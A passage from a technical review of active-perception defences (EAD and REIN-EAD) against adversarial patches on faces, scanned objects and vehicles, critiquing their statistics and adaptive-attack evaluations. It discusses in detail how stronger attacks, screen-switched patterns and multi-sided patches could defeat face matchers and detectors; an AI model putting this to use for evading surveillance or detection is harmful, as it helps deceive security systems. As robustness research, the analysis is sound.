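Attackers without access to the face matcher did no better against the active systems. Impersonation patches optimised on two other face networks succeeded 28% and 23% of the time with no defence, 4% to 5% with EAD and 2% with REIN-EAD. Two attacks that query a model instead of using its weights always succeeded against the undefended matcher, but only about 4% of the time against EAD and 1% to 2% against REIN-EAD. PatchZero trained on noise did as well as EAD here, at 3% to 4%.

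Neither system reduces accuracy on clean faces. EAD is 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the undefended matcher, although JPEG compression gains 1.1 points without any new views. Both active systems still misjudge about one clean pair in ten, a higher rate than the 7% at which 3DAdv succeeds in impersonation.

### Statistical uncertainty

The number of trials can be estimated from the published percentages. REIN-EAD's 7.37% fits 7 successes in 95 trials, and EAD's 7.21% fits 7 in 97. The missing pairs are probably ones the system got wrong even without a patch.

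If 7 of 95 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 4% to 14%. A result of zero, such as EAD's against MIM in dodging, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Most of the differences between EAD and REIN-EAD in these tests are too small to distinguish from chance. Across the four impersonation attacks, about 19 attempts succeed against EAD and about 13 against REIN-EAD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would take about 2,200 pairs for each system to distinguish a true rate of 7% from one of 5% with reasonable reliability.

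REIN-EAD's advantage over the passive defences is better supported. SAC trained on adversarial patches let through 21 of 95 impersonation attempts by the 3DAdv attack. The interval for the attack's success rate is therefore about 15% to 31%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for REIN-EAD.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* also reports a spread of 1.32 percentage points over five runs for REIN-EAD's 3DAdv result. This is smaller than the sampling error of about 2.7 points because every run tested the same people, so the spread does not show how much the result would change with other people.

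Small differences between the results are hard to interpret for two more reasons. The example figures in the two papers use different matching thresholds, a cosine similarity of 0.24 for EAD and 0.19 for REIN-EAD. A lower threshold makes impersonation easier and dodging harder, so identical systems would get different rates. The number of usable pairs also varies between defences. PatchZero's dodging rate of 50.88% against one of the transferred patches fits 29 of 57 pairs, so its rate and EAD's were not measured on the same set of people.

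### Larger patches

EAD was trained on patches that cover 10% of the picture. Wu and colleagues tested it with patches of 8%, 10% and 12%, and the REIN-EAD tests used the same sizes. The table shows 3DAdv's success rates in percent.

| Defence | Impersonation: 8% | 10% | 12% | Dodging: 8% | 10% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (adversarial) | 22.1 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| PatchZero (adversarial) | 27.4 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 30.6 |
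| EAD | 7.2 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| REIN-EAD | 7.4 | 9.5 | 15.8 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 34.0 |

The success rate of dodging attacks roughly doubles for both active systems when patch size increases from 10% to 12%. At 12%, neither system has a measurable advantage over PatchZero, which uses only a single image. Both papers describe their systems as generalising well to larger patches. That is fair for impersonation, at least for EAD, but not for dodging attacks that use 3DAdv.

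With a large patch, dodging is easier than impersonation because the patch only has to make the wearer look less like themselves. Covering more of the face helps with this, whatever the pattern. An impersonator must also look like a specific other person. Testing plain grey patches of the same sizes would show how much of the 34% comes from the adversarial pattern and how much from covering the face.

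Wu and colleagues also varied the number of optimisation rounds used to make each patch. EAD's results changed little. SAC and PatchZero did worse against patches made with fewer rounds, because these were less conspicuous and the patch finder missed more of them. EAD avoids this problem because it doesn't have to locate the patch.

### Scanned objects

REIN-EAD's tests on everyday objects are larger and use scans of real objects from OmniObject3D, a public collection. Removing categories with fewer than ten examples left 176 classes, with 4,409 objects for training and 1,192 for testing. The tests leave out EAD because the renderer does not provide the gradients needed to train it.

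The attacker paints the patch onto the object's surface, where it covers 20% of the object's bounding box as seen from the front. MIM optimises the patch for a single view. EoT shifts, rotates and flips the flat picture during optimisation. In each round, MeshAdv renders the object from 128 camera positions spread over the range in which the agent can move, so it is the most relevant of the three. The table also includes PAD. According to *RECLAIM*, PAD looks for regions that do not fit their surroundings and refines their outlines with a ready-made segmentation model. All figures are percentages.

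| Defence | Accuracy, no patch | MIM succeeds | EoT succeeds | MeshAdv succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 85.9 | 18.4 | 61.9 | 64.6 |
| PAD | 87.2 | 25.3 | 27.1 | 29.5 |
| DIFFender | 80.2 | 20.6 | 54.7 | 61.4 |
| SAC (adversarial) | 88.0 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| DOA | 87.3 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| PatchZero (adversarial) | 88.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
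| REIN-EAD | 88.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

These rates cover only objects that the system classifies correctly without a patch. For REIN-EAD, that is 1,060 of the 1,192 test objects, and MeshAdv causes it to misclassify 46 of them (4.34%). REIN-EAD therefore still classifies about 85% of all test objects correctly under that attack, compared with 81% for PatchZero and 3% for the undefended classifier.

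Under MeshAdv, REIN-EAD outperforms PatchZero by three percentage points, a gap that chance would not easily explain over more than 1,000 trials. But two defences that work on a single image already stop more than 92% of these attacks, so active perception adds only a modest improvement here, and it requires a moving camera.

The task is also easier than the face test because the camera can move beside or above the object. If the camera's position is spread evenly over the allowed angles, a flat patch on the front appears at less than half its full area from roughly 60% of them. This may explain much of REIN-EAD's low failure rate. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* reports that the agent also remained robust when the patch grew from 20% of the box to 25% and 30%, as expected if the agent often sees the object from the side.

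The two published failure cases show when moving around an object is not enough. In one, a patch covers the face of a green doll, and the agent keeps classifying the doll as broccoli. The face distinguishes the doll from other green things, but it is visible only from the side with the patch, so views from other sides just show more green material.

The attacker in the main test always puts the patch at the centre of the bounding box. An attacker who could choose the position would look for the most informative part of each object, so the 3% to 4% success rates probably underestimate the danger. The paper suggests paying more attention to important areas when placing training patches.

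In the other case, the object is a bitten apple. The bite changes its shape, the patch changes its appearance, and the agent remains uncertain to the end. Here the extra views do contain information about the object, but the agent has learned too little about bitten apples to use it. The paper proposes training on a wider variety of objects. That should help with bitten apples, but households contain many other damaged, folded or half-empty objects that the training may not cover.

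### Vehicles

The vehicle tests use average precision, so higher scores are better. Results range from partial recovery to almost complete protection, depending mainly on the scene and what the agent saw in training.

EAD's hardest test uses CARLA-GEAR, a tool that builds scenes in the CARLA driving simulator for testing vision models. The attacker puts the patch on a roadside billboard, where it covers 4% to 8% of the picture and makes the detector miss objects elsewhere in the scene. The detector is Mask R-CNN, a standard network that also outlines each object. One of the attacks, TIM, smooths its gradients so that the patch depends less on its exact position. Another, SIB, also disturbs the detector's internal features and works over a wide range of distances and angles. The scores are percentages averaged over 360 scenes.

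| Defence | No attack | MIM | TIM | SIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 30.6 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 45.8 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 36.4 |
| SAC (adversarial) | 46.5 | 33.3 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| PatchZero (adversarial) | 46.3 | 33.2 | 35.1 | 32.9 |
| EAD | 46.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 39.5 |

EAD has the best score under every attack, but it recovers only about half of the points lost to the patch. Under MIM, the undefended detector loses 16.0 points and EAD recovers 8.8 of them, or 55%. EAD recovers 54% under SIB and 41% under TIM. Local gradient smoothing, which needs one image and no training, scores only 1.5 to 3.1 points lower than EAD.

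REIN-EAD's test in CARLA produced very different results. The patch is on the side of the vehicle and covers 25% of the vehicle's bounding box as seen from the starting position. The test adds two attacks. UAP makes a single patch meant to hide any vehicle, and AdvCaT makes a camouflage of polygons in colours taken from the surroundings.

| Defence | No patch | EoT | SIB | UAP | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
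| None | 81.0 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 38.9 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 80.3 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 51.3 |
| SAC (adversarial) | 79.3 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 30.7 | 39.1 |
| PatchZero (adversarial) | 80.9 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 40.5 |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

REIN-EAD does not need to recognise a patch to defend against it, and its score hardly drops under any of the four attacks. The AdvCaT column is the best evidence in either paper for active perception over patch removal. PatchZero removes the noisy patterns well, but it does not recognise AdvCaT's camouflage as a patch, and its score falls to about that of the undefended detector.

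This test has a serious design weakness, however. All 41 vehicle models in the simulator appear in both training and testing. The developers changed the colours and backgrounds in training and used new locations for the test, but the agent had already seen every vehicle shape from all the allowed angles. Drivers meet far more than 41 kinds of vehicle, and the test provides little evidence of how well the defence works on vehicles the agent has never seen.

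EAD had no such advantage on the billboards, because it was trained on cars generated by EG3D and tested in CARLA. This change of simulator may explain more of the difference between the two results than the change from EAD to REIN-EAD. When *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* tested both on 200 generated cars, after training them on 800 others from the same generator, they did equally well. Both stayed between 91% and 92% under attacks that reduced the undefended detector from 88.6% to between 9% and 28%.

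The position of the patch may also matter. Moving around a car makes a patch on its side look smaller, but a patch on a billboard can stay in view while the camera looks for nearby cars. REIN-EAD has no published results on the billboard scenes, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

An earlier test by Wu and colleagues on generated cars shows why scores under attack should be compared with scores without a patch. Without a patch, EAD scored 75.9% and the undefended detector 63.4%. Under MIM with a rectangular patch, EAD still scored higher, at 58.8% compared with 48.8%, but it had lost 17.1 points and the undefended detector only 14.6. EAD's advantage under this attack came entirely from being better at finding cars in general. Under the other two attacks, EAD lost fewer points than the undefended detector.

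Part of that general improvement may come from how an active detector is scored. Its boxes presumably refer to the last picture it takes, so the agent has some influence over which picture is scored. The boxes treated as correct in this test also came from YOLOv5x, a larger detector, so the score measures agreement with that detector.

The same test varied the shape of the patch. EAD had trained only on rectangles, and with ellipses and diamonds of equal area it scored between 67% and 74%, ahead of every other defence. But these shapes were also weaker attacks, since the undefended detector scored about 56% against ellipses and 59% against diamonds, compared with about 49% against rectangles. Local gradient smoothing beat EAD in one case, against rectangles made with a standard gradient attack, by 64.8% to 64.1%. REIN-EAD later did well in CARLA against diamonds, ellipses, pentagons, octagons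 and stars, so patch shape does not seem to be a major weakness.

### How closely the simulations resemble real scenes

The three environments simplify different things. CelebA-3D starts from photographs of real people, but EG3D generates the unseen parts of each head. OmniObject3D has the true shape and surface of each object, although the developers reduced each scan from millions of triangles to 10,000. CARLA has complete street scenes, but its vehicles are computer models.

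Wu and colleagues measured how closely the faces rendered by EG3D match the original photographs. When the viewpoint is the same as in the photograph, the typical error in a colour value is about 22 of 255 levels, calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratio of 21.28 decibels. The mean similarity from random viewpoints is 0.58, which is only a moderate match. It corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees, within the matcher's threshold of about 76 degrees.

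If the system compares a rendering with an original photograph, a dodging patch therefore has to add only about 20 degrees. The simulation could make dodging, but not impersonation, look easier than it would be with a real face. It could also make the defence look stronger than it would be with real heads, because the agent trains and tests on heads from the same generator and may learn to use regularities in the generated side views that real heads do not have.

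The simulator also idealises the patch. It projects the patch's exact colours onto a flat surface at the correct angle, whereas a printer changes the colours and a pair of glasses bends the pattern. These changes would probably weaken the patch, but real cameras and lighting would also disturb the agent's views, so the attack success rate could rise or fall overall.

### Computing cost

According to the published figures, training EAD for faces takes 175 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and training REIN-EAD takes 188. These two active systems fall between SAC and PatchZero, which need 104, and DOA, which needs 376.

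The training-time figure for REIN-EAD is uncertain. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* says that REIN-EAD trains faster than EAD, which contradicts its own table. It also describes training on four GPUs for 2.5 hours and eight for about 12 hours, a total of only 107 GPU-hours. Precomputing the adversarial patches adds just 20 minutes on eight GPUs.

Once trained, EAD and REIN-EAD each need about 11.5 milliseconds per instance on a high-end graphics card. The image network takes 8.13 milliseconds, the transformer 3.19 and the policy 0.18. DOA, which runs the same kind of image network once, takes 8.10 milliseconds, so the 11.5 figure almost certainly covers a single view. EAD's four views would then take about 46 milliseconds and REIN-EAD's 16 views about 184. SAC, the slowest passive defence in the comparison, takes 26. The paper's statement that REIN-EAD is faster than SAC and local gradient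 smoothing is therefore true for a single view but probably not for all 16.

Even 184 milliseconds would be acceptable for many uses. For comparison, *RECLAIM* reports 548.9 milliseconds per control step for a defence that only edits a robot's camera image. Moving the camera is likely to take longer, and the published times exclude it. If a motorised camera needs half a second to reach each new position and settle, EAD's three movements take 1.5 seconds and REIN-EAD's 15 take 7.5 seconds. A person at a door could wait 7.5 seconds, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about 100 metres in that time.

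## Can an attacker who knows about the defence defeat it?

Most of the attacks in the simulation tests are not designed with the defence in mind. An attacker who knows that EAD moves its camera and fuses what it sees can account for both when searching for a patch. Wu and colleagues tried four such attacks on EAD, and the most successful let the wearer dodge recognition in 22% of attempts. Attacks of this kind on REIN-EAD succeeded at most 8% of the time on faces and 29% on everyday objects. Other defences did much worse. However, several details suggest that the attacks on faces were weak, so the true rates could be considerably higher.

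### Why a failed attack proves little

When an attack on a defence fails, it may only show that the attacker searched badly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this happens often. They examined nine defences against faint noise that had been accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, so the attacker's search failed even though effective noise patterns still existed. With better search methods, they defeated six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and defeated the seventh in part. One form of adversarial training, which does not hide its gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

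A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker in three ways. It may contain a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. It may behave randomly, so a single run misleads the attacker. Or it may run a neural network several times and feed each output into the next run, which multiplies the gradient repeatedly until it almost vanishes or becomes enormous. EAD closely fits the third description because it feeds its belief back into the network after every view.

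Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a test with useless gradients:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than an attack that takes many.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial patterns where gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase the success rate.

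Most of these signs follow from the principle that an attacker with more knowledge or freedom should never do worse than one with less, because they can ignore the advantage.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but these were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen defences they examined, although almost all of the developers had run adaptive attacks. Some developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a quantity that could be very high while the model still gave the right answer, so even finding its maximum might not produce a successful attack. Tramèr's team calls such a quantity inconsistent. The team's attacks were consistently simpler than the developers', but each defence needed a different one.

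Some published defences still fail against an attacker who knows about them. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, describes a defence accepted at a top conference that failed when he changed one line of code. Another one-line change then broke the repaired version. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests protections for chatbots, argues that an evaluation is convincing only if it uses strong attackers who adapt to the defence, and that fixed attacks or small computing budgets make robust defences look easier to build than they are. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same point about instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. For robots and vehicles, *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) adds that a test should search for the camera positions, layouts and lighting in which an attack works best,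 rather than average over them.

### The four attacks

The first attack on EAD averages over random movements. The attacker pretends that the policy doesn't exist and that the camera moves at random within its limits. In each round, they render several random episodes with the current patch, run the perception model on each whole series of views, and adjust the patch to increase the average loss at the end:

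$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_1,\,a_i\sim U}\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat y_4,\, y)\big]$$

Here $s_1$ is the starting position and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the allowed movements. A patch that works for all movements should also work for the ones EAD chooses.

The second attack is designed to corrupt the final belief $b_4$. The patch is chosen to maximise the squared distance $\lVert b_4-b_4^{+}\rVert^2$, where $b_4^{+}$ is the belief that the same views would produce without a patch.

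The third attack is meant to make the policy output a movement of zero, so that the camera stays where it started and EAD gets the same picture four times. The attacker also tries to make EAD's prediction from that picture wrong.

The fourth attack follows the gradient through the whole episode, including the patch's effect on the camera's movements. Wu and colleagues fit this into the memory of a single consumer graphics card by using gradient checkpointing, which discards most intermediate results and recomputes them when needed.

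The table shows success rates in percent, with the unadapted 3DAdv attack for comparison.

| Attack | EAD, impersonation | EAD, dodging | REIN-EAD, impersonation | REIN-EAD, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DAdv, not adapted | 7.21 | 13.68 | 7.37 | 13.54 |
| Averaging over random movements | 8.33 | 22.11 | 4.21 | 8.16 |
| Corrupting the belief | 1.04 | 10.11 | 2.11 | 3.06 |
| Freezing the policy | 9.38 | 16.84 | 2.17 | 2.06 |
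| Gradients through the whole episode | 7.29 | 15.79 | – | – |

The last attack is missing for REIN-EAD because its developers could not extend it from four steps to 16.

These rates are far below those of the passive defences under their own adaptive attacks. Local gradient smoothing let through 38% of impersonation attempts and 79% of dodging attempts. When trained on adversarial patches, SAC let through 52% and 85%, and PatchZero 61% and 69%. But the comparison is uneven, because attacks on image-cleaning defences use a well-tested way of getting gradients past the cleaning step, while the attacks on EAD were new and came from its own developers.

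### How strong were the attacks on faces?

The clearest problem is in the results for REIN-EAD, where the averaging attack did worse than 3DAdv, even though it builds on 3DAdv and also knows about the fusion network. Its success rate was 4.21%, compared with 7.37% for 3DAdv, in impersonation, and 8.16%, compared with 13.54%, in dodging. These gaps amount to about three and five people, so chance could explain them, but a strong adaptive attack should have done clearly better. An attacker who knows about the defence could have used the 3DAdv patch instead, so the adaptive rates cannot be the worst case.

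*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* also gives "worst-case" rates of 7.37% for impersonation and 14.43% for dodging, both higher than any of its three adaptive results. The impersonation rate is the same as the 3DAdv figure, and the source of the dodging rate is unclear. These are still the safer figures to quote.

EAD's ablation points to the same weakness. One version combined the learned fusion network with random camera movements, which is the situation the averaging attack assumes. The attack should have worked best here, but it succeeded 31.13% of the time, compared with 30.77% for 3DAdv. Either the fusion network is very hard to attack directly, or the attack's search made little progress.

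The search was fairly small. It used the same settings as 3DAdv, 150 rounds with 10 samples each, and considered only patches that a face generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 rounds, continuing until the attack stopped improving.

There may also be a problem with the random movements. In the printed formula, each movement starts from the previous position and can be as large as 20 degrees to either side, and nothing keeps the total within the camera's range. After three movements, the camera would typically be about 20 degrees from where it started. After 15 movements, it would be about 45 degrees away:

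$$\frac{20^\circ}{\sqrt{3}}\times\sqrt{3} = 20^\circ, \qquad \frac{20^\circ}{\sqrt{3}}\times\sqrt{15} \approx 45^\circ$$

The real camera never moves more than 20 degrees to either side of the front. If the program follows the formula literally, the attack on REIN-EAD uses many views that the camera cannot take. If the program stops the camera at its limits, many of the simulated views will cluster there. Either could explain why the attack got weaker when the horizon rose from four steps to 16. REIN-EAD may also be harder to fool because it collects four times as many views, but this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

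### Objectives that miss their target

The belief-corrupting attack has a fault that Tramèr and colleagues call inconsistency. Moving the belief far from its normal value does not guarantee a wrong answer, because the belief may change in ways that are irrelevant to the person's identity. The objective is even less suitable for impersonation. If Anna wants to pass for Ben, the patch has to move her belief towards Ben's. Pushing it away from Anna's in an arbitrary direction is unlikely to bring it close enough to Ben's to count as a match, so it is unsurprising that only one of about 96 impersonation attempts succeeded.

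A more suitable version of the attack would imitate what Tramèr's team calls a feature adversary, which chooses an example from the wrong class and makes the network's internal features match that example's. Neither EAD paper reports such an attack on the belief.

The policy-freezing attack has a different problem. Both papers print its objective as

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_1}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\hat y,\, y) + c\,\lVert \pi\rVert^2\Big]$$

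where $\pi$ stands for the movement that the policy outputs and $c = 100$. The attacker wants this movement to be zero, but the plus sign rewards large movements. Take the earlier example of a movement 8 degrees left and 3 degrees up, and suppose that the loss is 2.0. In radians, the squared size of the movement is about 0.022, so the second term is 2.2. The printed objective gives this patch a score of 4.2, while a patch with the same loss that holds the camera still scores only 2.0. With a minus sign, the moving camera would score −0.2 and the still one 2.0, as intended.

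The plus sign may be only a printing error. The public description of the code for *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* doesn't settle this, because none of the five attacks it lists (MIM, EoT, 3DAdv and two that query the model) is adaptive. If the experiments did use the plus sign, the results for this attack don't show how easily a patch can freeze the policy. The attack produced the highest impersonation rate of the four on EAD, 9.38%, which would be a little surprising if it did the opposite of its aim. But the first term of the objective rewards wrong predictions with either sign, so this result doesn't rule out that the experiments used the plus sign.

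### Following the gradient through an episode

The fourth attack uses the most information about EAD, but it succeeded in 15.79% of dodging attempts, compared with 22.11% for the averaging attack, which ignores the policy. Wu and colleagues suggest that vanishing or exploding gradients weakened the fourth attack, and that averaging over random movements reduces this problem.

That explanation is plausible. A patch influences EAD's final answer by two routes. It changes every picture, and the embedding of each picture goes directly into the fusion network. It also changes the camera's movements, and therefore what all later pictures show. The gradient through this second route is a product of one factor per step. If each factor is 5, the product is 125 after three steps and about 30 billion after 15.

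Exploding gradients seem more likely than vanishing ones. If the gradient along the second route vanished, the direct influence of each picture would remain, and the attack should do about as well as averaging. An exploding gradient would overwhelm that useful signal. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two attacks differ by only six people out of 95.

Whatever makes the search difficult, a better patch may still exist. Vanishing and exploding gradients have made other defences look stronger than they were. Athalye and colleagues dealt with them by reformulating the search to avoid the long chain of computation. A similar test for EAD could run the real policy to see where the camera goes, then treat those positions as fixed while computing the gradient.

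REIN-EAD still lacks this test. Four steps take 90 gigabytes of memory, so 16 would take about 360 without checkpointing. With checkpointing, the program can process one view at a time and store little more than the embeddings of the others, so a longer episode should mainly take more time. The obstacle was therefore probably engineering. Even an attack on REIN-EAD's first four steps would have been informative, because the other attacks either leave out its policy or have a doubtful objective.

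Black-box attacks on faces, whether transferred from other networks or based on queries, succeeded less often than white-box 3DAdv, so one of the warning signs is absent. Query attacks don't need gradients, so their lower success rate is mildly reassuring if they queried the complete system with its moving camera.

### The results on everyday objects

For scanned objects, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* reports only the averaging attack, because it was the most successful in the face tests. The table compares this attack's success rate, in percent, with that of MeshAdv, which also prepares its patch for the camera's whole range but does not account for the defence.

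| Defence | MeshAdv | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 64.6 | 93.5 |
| PAD | 29.5 | 90.5 |
| PatchZero (adversarial) | 7.5 | 80.7 |
| DOA | 7.3 | 59.8 |
| SAC (adversarial) | 10.5 | 57.0 |
| DIFFender | 61.4 | 45.1 |
| REIN-EAD | 4.3 | 29.0 |

REIN-EAD has the lowest rate by a wide margin. It still classifies about 63% of all 1,192 test objects correctly under the adaptive attack, compared with 44% for DIFFender and 17% for PatchZero. This is the best evidence that active perception helps against an informed attacker, although part of the benefit may come from moving to where the patch is out of view.

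Against REIN-EAD, the adaptive attack nonetheless succeeds nearly seven times as often as MeshAdv. Both attacks account for a moving camera, so most of the increase probably comes from including the fusion network in the search. The same change did not improve the attack on faces. The task may explain part of this difference, because the object patches are larger and any of 175 wrong labels counts as a success. But the difference also suggests that a better search would raise the success rates on faces. The adaptive attack's 29% success rate on objects is also a lower limit, because the attack leaves out the policy and the developers reported no other adaptive attack on objects.

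The DOA row shows that results from standard attacks can be misleading. DOA only changes the classifier's weights, so there is no separate cleaning step to bypass, and an ordinary white-box attack on those weights should already be as strong as an adaptive one. The rise from 7.3% to 59.8% therefore suggests that the standard attacks used the original classifier's gradients rather than DOA's. PatchZero, which looked almost as good as REIN-EAD under MeshAdv, also failed against most adaptive attacks.

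### Choosing the easiest target

All these rates are averages over people or objects that the experimenters selected. A real attacker can choose. Suppose someone wants to get through a door and does not mind whose name the camera returns. If a patch works for 7.37% of randomly chosen targets, and 30 people are allowed through, the chance that at least one of them is a usable target is

$$1-(1-0.0737)^{30} \approx 90\%$$

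The calculation assumes that successes with different targets are independent. Some wearers are probably harder to disguise than others, which would lower the figure, but the attacker's chance would still be much higher than 7%.

An attacker with a copy of the system can also try several attacks beforehand and wear whichever patch works. The published tables give a separate rate for each attack, but not the share of people for whom at least one succeeds. For the four adaptive dodging attacks on EAD, that share could be anywhere from 22% to 65%, depending on how often the attacks succeed for the same people.

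Patch size also matters. The adaptive tests on faces used patches covering 8% of the picture, but even unadapted 3DAdv patches let the wearer dodge both systems about 34% of the time when they covered 12%. An obvious next test would be an adaptive attack with the larger patch.

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published an attack on EAD or REIN-EAD. That is weak evidence in their favour, because a careful attack takes time and few researchers may have tried. The trained models and a set of ready-made adversarial faces are public, so outsiders could test the defences. They would have to compute new patches, however, because *The Attacker Moves Second* warns against relying on a fixed set of attacks like the ready-made one.

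### Patterns that change

EAD and its tests assume that the pattern stays the same throughout an episode. A screen could instead show a different pattern for each camera position. Hoory and colleagues (2020) built an attack of this kind in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*. They fixed flat screens to a car and switched between prepared patches depending on the camera's position.

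Changing the pattern removes the compromise that a printed patch has to make. If $\mathcal{L}(p,s)$ is the loss that pattern $p$ causes from camera position $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_p \mathcal{L}(p,s)\Big]\ \geq\ \max_p\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathcal{L}(p,s)\big]$$

The left side chooses the best pattern for each position, while the right side must use one pattern for all of them. Suppose one pattern fools the matcher 90% of the time when viewed from the left and 20% from the right, and another does the reverse. Printed on paper, either pattern works 55% of the time if both directions are equally common. A screen that switches between them to suit the viewing direction works 90% of the time.

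A changing pattern can therefore remove the weak views that EAD looks for. If every pattern causes the face to be misidentified as the same person, the views will also agree more than they would with a printed patch. EAD does not train its fusion network on this case, because each training episode uses a single patch.

*Embodied Adversarial Attack* (2023) gives the attacker its own agent, which observes a driving scene, estimates how the target looks from the victim's position, and adjusts a laser in real time. Like REIN-EAD, the agent learns its policy through reinforcement learning.

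A predictable camera is a weakness against an attacker who knows about the defence. During tests, REIN-EAD's object classifier uses the policy's output directly, so the same belief always produces the same movement. An attacker with a copy of the system and a good estimate of what the camera has seen could predict its next position and prepare a pattern for it. Random movements would be harder to predict, but in the EAD ablation they raised the success rate of the 3DAdv attack from about 11% to 31%.

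Using a screen to show a changing pattern also has practical drawbacks for the attacker. The attacker must know where the camera is, a screen is easier to notice than paper, and it is hard to fit one into a pair of glasses. A second camera in another place would see a pattern meant for the first. An attacker may not need a screen, though, as the static camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* shows.

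### Patterns on several sides

An attacker who expects the camera to move around an object can also leave it no clean side to look at. Consider a box with a patch on its front, which appears at $\cos\alpha$ times its full width from an angle $\alpha$ to the side. If a second patch of the same width covers the neighbouring side, the total visible width is

$$\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha$$

The visible amount of the pattern is 1 from the front, 1.41 from 45 degrees and 1 again from the side, so the camera never sees less of it than it saw from the front unless it moves above the box or round to another side.

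Some attacks already work from multiple viewpoints. The AdvTexture outfit in the PBCAT tests is one example, and *Beyond the Patch* (2026) replaces flat patches with solid adversarial objects that keep working as a robot's camera moves.

REIN-EAD's tests do not include this kind of coverage, because each object or vehicle carries a single patch. Even AdvCaT, which comes from work on adversarial clothing, is limited to one patch on the side of the vehicle. REIN-EAD's high score against AdvCaT therefore does not show how well the defence would work if the same camouflage covered every side of a car.

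## What happens when a real camera moves past a printed patch?

All the experiments in both EAD papers use rendered scenes, although the papers present the method as suited to the real world. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* presents training without a differentiable renderer as a step towards practical use, but reports no test with a physical camera and a printed patch. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* nevertheless describes EAD as a defence for "real-world 3D settings". No physical test of a camera that learned to choose its views as a defence against patches has since become widely known.

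Most of the physical evidence comes from cameras on cars. A car's camera moves, and its software may use information from earlier frames, but the road determines the views. These tests therefore give fairly direct evidence about what motion and memory contribute, but only indirect evidence about choosing where to look.

### The dispute over moving cameras

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that motion makes adversarial road signs mostly harmless. They expected a pattern to work only within a small range of distances. A car approaching an altered stop sign would misread it only briefly, so a running majority vote over the video frames would give the right answer.

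Researchers printed altered photographs of stop signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. One of their attacks changed the photograph in many small steps. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 29% of the signs altered this way and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it found 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the unaltered signs became harder to detect from further away, while the altered ones became no easier. Lu's team also tested YOLO on printed signs with patterns computed to fool a separate road-sign classifier, and one of these attacks became more effective with distance. YOLO detected 47% of those altered signs at 0.5 metres and only 7% at 1.5 metres, while its rate for the matching unaltered signs fell from 67% to 30%. Lu's team attributes this to the attack's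 coarser pattern, which remained visible from further away.

The team also attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector, which processed two frames per second, mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. But moving the camera easily defeated these attacks because the team had computed each pattern for a single image, without allowing for changes in distance or angle. The team ends the paper by asking whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

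Athalye and colleagues soon fooled a classifier from many viewpoints using expectation over transformation, which averages the attack over many views. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial surface colours, allowing for camera noise, lighting and printing errors, and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle, as intended, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and was right in 2. For the baseball, the target was "espresso", and the figures were 59, 31 and 10. A majority vote across each object's photographs would therefore have returned "rifle" and "espresso". The classifier labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time.

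In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested altered road signs from a moving car. They optimised their patterns on real photographs taken from different distances and angles, as well as on artificially transformed ones. Then they drove towards each altered stop sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone and classifying every tenth frame. A poster covering the whole sign made the classifier label it "Speed Limit 45" in every sampled frame. Black and white stickers did so in 84.8% of sampled frames, and similar stickers fooled a second classifier in 87.5%.

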